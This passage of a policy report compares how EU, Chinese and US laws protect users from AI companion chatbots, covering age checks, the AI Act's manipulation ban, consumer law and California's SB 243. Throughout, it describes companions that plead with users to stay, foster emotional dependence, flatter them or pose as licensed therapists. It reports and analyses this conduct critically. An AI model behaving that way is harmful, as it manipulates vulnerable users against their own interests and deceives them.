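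Checking everyone's age means collecting data from adults as well as children. One Reddit user described leaving a platform that asked for a face scan, for fear of being hacked or identified. Age estimates can also be wrong. Registered minors hold about a tenth of Character.AI's US accounts. If an estimator were right 90% of the time for both minors and adults, then out of 1,000 US accounts it would correctly flag 90 minors, miss 10 and wrongly flag 90 adults. Half the people flagged would be adults, who would have to prove their age another way or accept the restrictions.

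New York limits how intrusive age checks can be. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information immediately after the check, and cannot use it for anything else. They may accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

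Adults can also skip the check and use a chatbot without the restricted features. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet loses little by doing so, but a diabetic who wants an assistant to remember her condition has to accept a less useful product to keep her privacy. This is another reason to narrow the memory rule.

Ambrose proposes a less intrusive system, in which parents can set a "child flag" once on a device and apps have to check for it. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot companies would not need to collect identity documents. But the flag is optional, so apps would treat children as adults if their parents never set it, and the French survey suggests that many parents don't know how much their children use AI.

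A flag would still be useful as one signal among several. Providers could apply children's protections whenever a device carries the flag or the user says they are under 18, and ask for stronger proof of age only before unlocking the riskiest features, such as sexual role-play. By default, chatbots should not pressure any user to stay or encourage them to keep secrets from people who could help, so that a child who gets past the age check is still protected from both.

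## How well does the law protect adult users?

Adults have less legal protection from companion chatbots than children do, and few laws both set a strong rule and let users enforce it. China forbids companions from inducing emotional dependence but leaves enforcement mainly to the state. California lets injured users sue, but its law requires few protections for adults. The European Union bans manipulation only when it is likely to cause significant harm. A companion that pleads with a woman not to go to bed is a useful test of all three approaches.

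### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that combine three elements:

- **A manipulative technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive methods.
- **Distorted behaviour:** these methods aim to impair, or do impair, someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.
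- **Significant harm:** that choice harms the person or someone else significantly, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator must also show a plausible causal link between these elements. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets each one. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding, so courts may disagree.

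The plea probably satisfies the first element. The Commission counts techniques that exploit psychological vulnerabilities, even if nobody intended them to. It also counts influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an obvious guilt trip can qualify. A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

Distorted behaviour is harder to show. The woman's decision changed, since she meant to go to bed and stayed for half an hour. But the Act requires a substantial loss of her ability to decide, and she knew how late it was and could have closed the app. Regulators would normally consider the average person in the affected group, but the Commission says they may consider the individual instead where manipulation is highly personalised. That would help a user whose companion has learned over a year which appeals she finds hardest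 to refuse.

Half an hour of lost sleep is not significant harm. However, the Commission would consider cumulative effects, the number of people affected, their vulnerability and how long the harm lasts, so a year of nightly pleas could qualify even though a single plea does not. In its guidelines, the Commission says that a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour may cause significant harm, such as suicidal behaviour. It also says that the ban does not cover a companion that is humanlike and engaging but not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

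To place a real product between those examples, regulators need evidence they mostly lack. In Kirk's month-long trial, users became more attached to warmer chatbots but showed no measurable loss of wellbeing on average. A regulator would need the provider's records of its heaviest users, or well-documented individual cases.

### Does the ban cover psychological harm?

The summary of BEUC's report with the Sciences Po clinic says the harm threshold often excludes psychological harm, but the main text accepts that the ban covers such harm and calls the threshold "slightly excessive". The Commission's guidance supports the main text's version. It lists psychological harm alongside physical and financial harm, and acknowledges that psychological harm may build up slowly and be difficult to measure.

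The law therefore covers psychological harm, but such harm is hard to prove. BEUC's better objection is that a harm threshold permits any manipulation below it. On a rights-based approach, a company that manipulates a user can wrong her even before she becomes ill. But breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and reserving these for serious cases is reasonable if another law deals with the rest.

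Article 5(1)(b) separately bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Regulators do not have to show that the practice impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. A user with long-term depression might qualify through disability, but the Commission says that loneliness does not count, because anyone may experience it. BEUC objects that companions target lonely people more than almost anyone else. The Commission replies that exploiting loneliness may still breach Article 5(1)(a), but regulators would then have to show impaired decision-making.

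National market surveillance authorities enforce these bans, and anyone can complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the enforcement system as "highly fragmented and decentralized". A successful complaint could get the product changed or withdrawn, but the Act does not compensate the complainant, who would need to use liability law instead. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software and medically recognised psychological damage, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive would not help someone who had lost sleep without becoming ill.

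### What European consumer law adds

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority must show that a misleading or aggressive practice was likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. It does not have to show significant harm. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts a decision to continue using a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. On that reading, staying in a chat could count too, and an AI companion's message pleading with the user to stay could be an aggressive practice even if the user buys nothing.

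Since 2022, EU law has also required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract. This is the closest thing European adults have to an enforceable right against chatbots that manipulate them into staying when they say goodbye. Few people would sue over half an hour of lost time, so enforcement depends largely on consumer groups bringing joint claims, which BEUC wants the EU to make easier.

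The average-consumer test is another obstacle to protecting adult users. Courts imagine someone reasonably well informed and observant, who might be expected to just log off. They can apply a different standard when a practice affects an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, but that list does not include loneliness. BEUC thinks the legal case is stronger against advertising that gives software human qualities, such as Character.AI's former slogan "AI that feels alive".

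The planned Digital Fairness Act could make such cases simpler. BEUC wants it to ban addictive features, exploitative personalisation and AI that impersonates licensed professionals. If the Act banned specific tactics, such as pressuring users who try to leave, an authority could prove a breach from chat logs without having to show how an average consumer would have reacted.

### China's interim measures

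China's rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, address emotional dependence much more directly. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Xinhua reports that the rules exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research.

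Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists six prohibited activities. One is pandering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. Another is using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Both prohibitions apply to adults. The woman's companion clearly risks breaking these rules, as does a chatbot that always sides with its user against his sister. An authority might still have to show some damage to relationships or interests, but the rules as Guo describes them don't require that damage to be "significant".

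Providers must also show users a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, display a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme distress. They must protect chats with measures such as encryption and let users copy or delete them. They may not share chats with third parties without consent, unless the law requires it.

That exception matters because the measures protect the state as well as users. Their stated aims include national security, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, among the five bodies that issued them. The first prohibition on Guo's list is on content that endangers national security or incites people to subvert the state. A provider that monitors conversations for despair can also monitor them for dissent, so users gain protection from the company but remain exposed to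 the government. Someone who is depressed because of how officials treated him may not feel able to say so.

The Chinese paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) argues that the rules should define key concepts better and separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. It also argues that the rules should consider a user's mental condition when determining who needs special protection.

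Users' strongest right under the measures is control of their data. China's general privacy law already lets people sue a company that refuses a valid request for their personal information. The ban on inducing dependence relies mostly on regulators for enforcement, and they can also supervise providers through security assessments and algorithm filings. A user who became dependent would probably have to claim compensation under general civil law.

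### What twelve American states require

The United States has no single legal model for companion bots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

All twelve state laws require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship, but five cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Washington requires providers to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid such claims only to minors. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response when a user repeatedly shows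 signs of crisis. Oregon also requires clinical expertise to guide the chatbot's response if a user remains suicidal after receiving a helpline number.

Colorado also bars chatbots from posing as lawyers, dietitians or health care providers. That would help an adult like Maya, the invented user whose Character.AI "therapist" sometimes claimed professional standing.

Adults get much less protection from manipulation than minors do. Ten of the states impose extra duties when the user is a minor. These duties generally include measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence. A provider that stops its chatbot from pleading with 17-year-olds to stay when they say goodbye could usually allow the pleading again once they turn 18 without breaking these laws.

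### Suing under California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law may therefore cover a general-purpose assistant that can also comfort a user, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about such products.

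The law gives operators two main duties toward adult users. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users in danger to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made. The law requires regular reminders to take a break only for users the operator knows are minors.

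The law's most unusual feature is its private right of action, which lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. Someone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fixed minimum matters because it is hard to put a dollar value on emotional harm, and the chance to recover legal fees makes it easier to find a lawyer. The National Law Review notes that California's earlier law on bots relied on the state to enforce it. The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the newer law has no civil penalties, so users' lawsuits are its main means of enforcement.

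This right to sue is limited by the duties the law imposes. SB 243 does not forbid a companion to plead with an adult, so the woman could not sue under it for being kept up. A suicidal user who received no referral would have a better case, but the operator might reply that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee that the protocol works every time. Courts will have to decide whether one failed response is a violation and whether distress alone is enough of an injury.

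### Federal complaints and bills

At the federal level, adults depend mainly on the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In January 2025, three organisations filed a 67-page complaint with the agency about Replika's developer, Luka. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that they alleged fake testimonials, deceptive marketing and sales tactics that exploited users' vulnerabilities. The complaint does not oblige the FTC to act.

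The claim about testimonials is the most straightforward, because an advertisement can be deceptive without making anyone ill. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In a 1980 policy statement, the agency said that emotional effects would not ordinarily be enough. American law therefore has a harm threshold similar to the one BEUC criticises in Europe. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

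State attorneys general can use their own powers to sue chatbot companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies the first state action against an AI chatbot.

The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell all users that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from the same year, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems. As introduced, the AI LEAD Act would do more for injured adults, because it would let them seek compensation, while the GUARD Act would give them another notice.

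### Could free-speech law block these rules?

American companies can challenge these laws under the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to compel speech. In November 2026 the technology trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the case as being about the state forcing websites to deliver its message. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

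Those cases concern social media, and a rule that companions such as Replika must tell users they are talking to an AI should be easier to defend. The Supreme Court has given governments more room to make companies disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product than to make them endorse a disputed opinion. A required warning that companions cause loneliness would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge, since the evidence is mixed. SB 243's required statement that companions "may not be suitable for some minors" falls somewhere in between.

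Rules about what a chatbot may say, such as a ban on flattery, regulate the content of messages. If those messages count as protected speech, the government usually has to meet a demanding test to defend such rules in court. The judge in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's messages are protected speech. A state could reduce the risk that a court strikes down its law by regulating how companies treat users rather than which ideas a chatbot may express. For example, it could require an exit button that ends the conversation at once, or forbid companies to use conversations about grief to time sales offers.

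### Does it help to tell users they are talking to AI?

To protect adults, lawmakers most often require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI. The AI Act has required this since August 2026, unless it is obvious, and all twelve American state laws include some form of the requirement. Disclosure costs little and is relatively safe from free-speech challenges, but it is poorly suited to addressing emotional dependence because most companion users already know they are talking to an AI.

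The Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) argues that disclosure alone may do little, and the experiments on farewells and flattering advice support this. The European Commission also accepts that a chatbot can significantly manipulate people even when there is a notice.

A notice is still useful against deception, such as a call in a relative's cloned voice or a "therapist" whom the user believes to be a licensed person. It may also help a user who is losing track of what is real, although it is unlikely to change the minds of people with firmly held delusions. Liu Xiaochun, a legal scholar quoted by Xinhua, proposes reminding users when they begin to confuse virtual and real relationships, and encouraging them to talk to friends and family. That is more sensible than repeating the same label to everyone, but people who have no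 friends or family to talk to need more help than this.

Reminders to take a break interrupt the conversation instead of correcting a belief. A reminder after two hours gives users a natural point to stop, and an adult who wants to continue can dismiss it. But reminders will do little if the companion then asks the user to stay, so they need to come with a rule against that kind of pressure.

### Which laws give users enforceable rights?

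The table compares the main laws from the point of view of an adult whose companion repeatedly pleads with her to stay.

| Law | Does it restrict the pleas? | Who enforces it | What she can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | National authorities | A right to complain; compensation only under other laws |
| EU unfair-practices law | Possibly, without that threshold | Authorities, consumers and consumer groups | Compensation or an end to the contract, depending on national rules |
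| China's interim measures | Probably, if they induce dependence or manipulate her decisions | Regulators | Copies of her chats and their deletion |
| California's SB 243 | No | Injured users | Damages, a court order and legal fees, but only for breaches of other duties |
| US FTC Act | Possibly, if deceptive or unfair | The FTC | No claim of her own |

The AI Act's ban and most of China's measures regulate products. They can protect millions of people at once, including those who would never sue, but a harmed user depends on an official deciding to act. SB 243 lets users sue, but the duties it imposes on companies are modest. European consumer law comes closest to offering both a relevant rule and a personal remedy, although courts have yet to establish that it covers a chatbot's pleas for a user to stay. The GDPR also gives users enforceable rights over their data, but those rights don't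 stop a companion chatbot from pressuring them to stay.

California's law already includes a right to sue, so a short amendment could improve it by adding a duty not to obstruct or pressure adults who say they want to leave. A user could then prove a violation with her own chat history, without having to show that the companion had made her dependent. She would still need to show an injury, unless the amendment also made clear that losing sleep or being talked out of leaving was enough.
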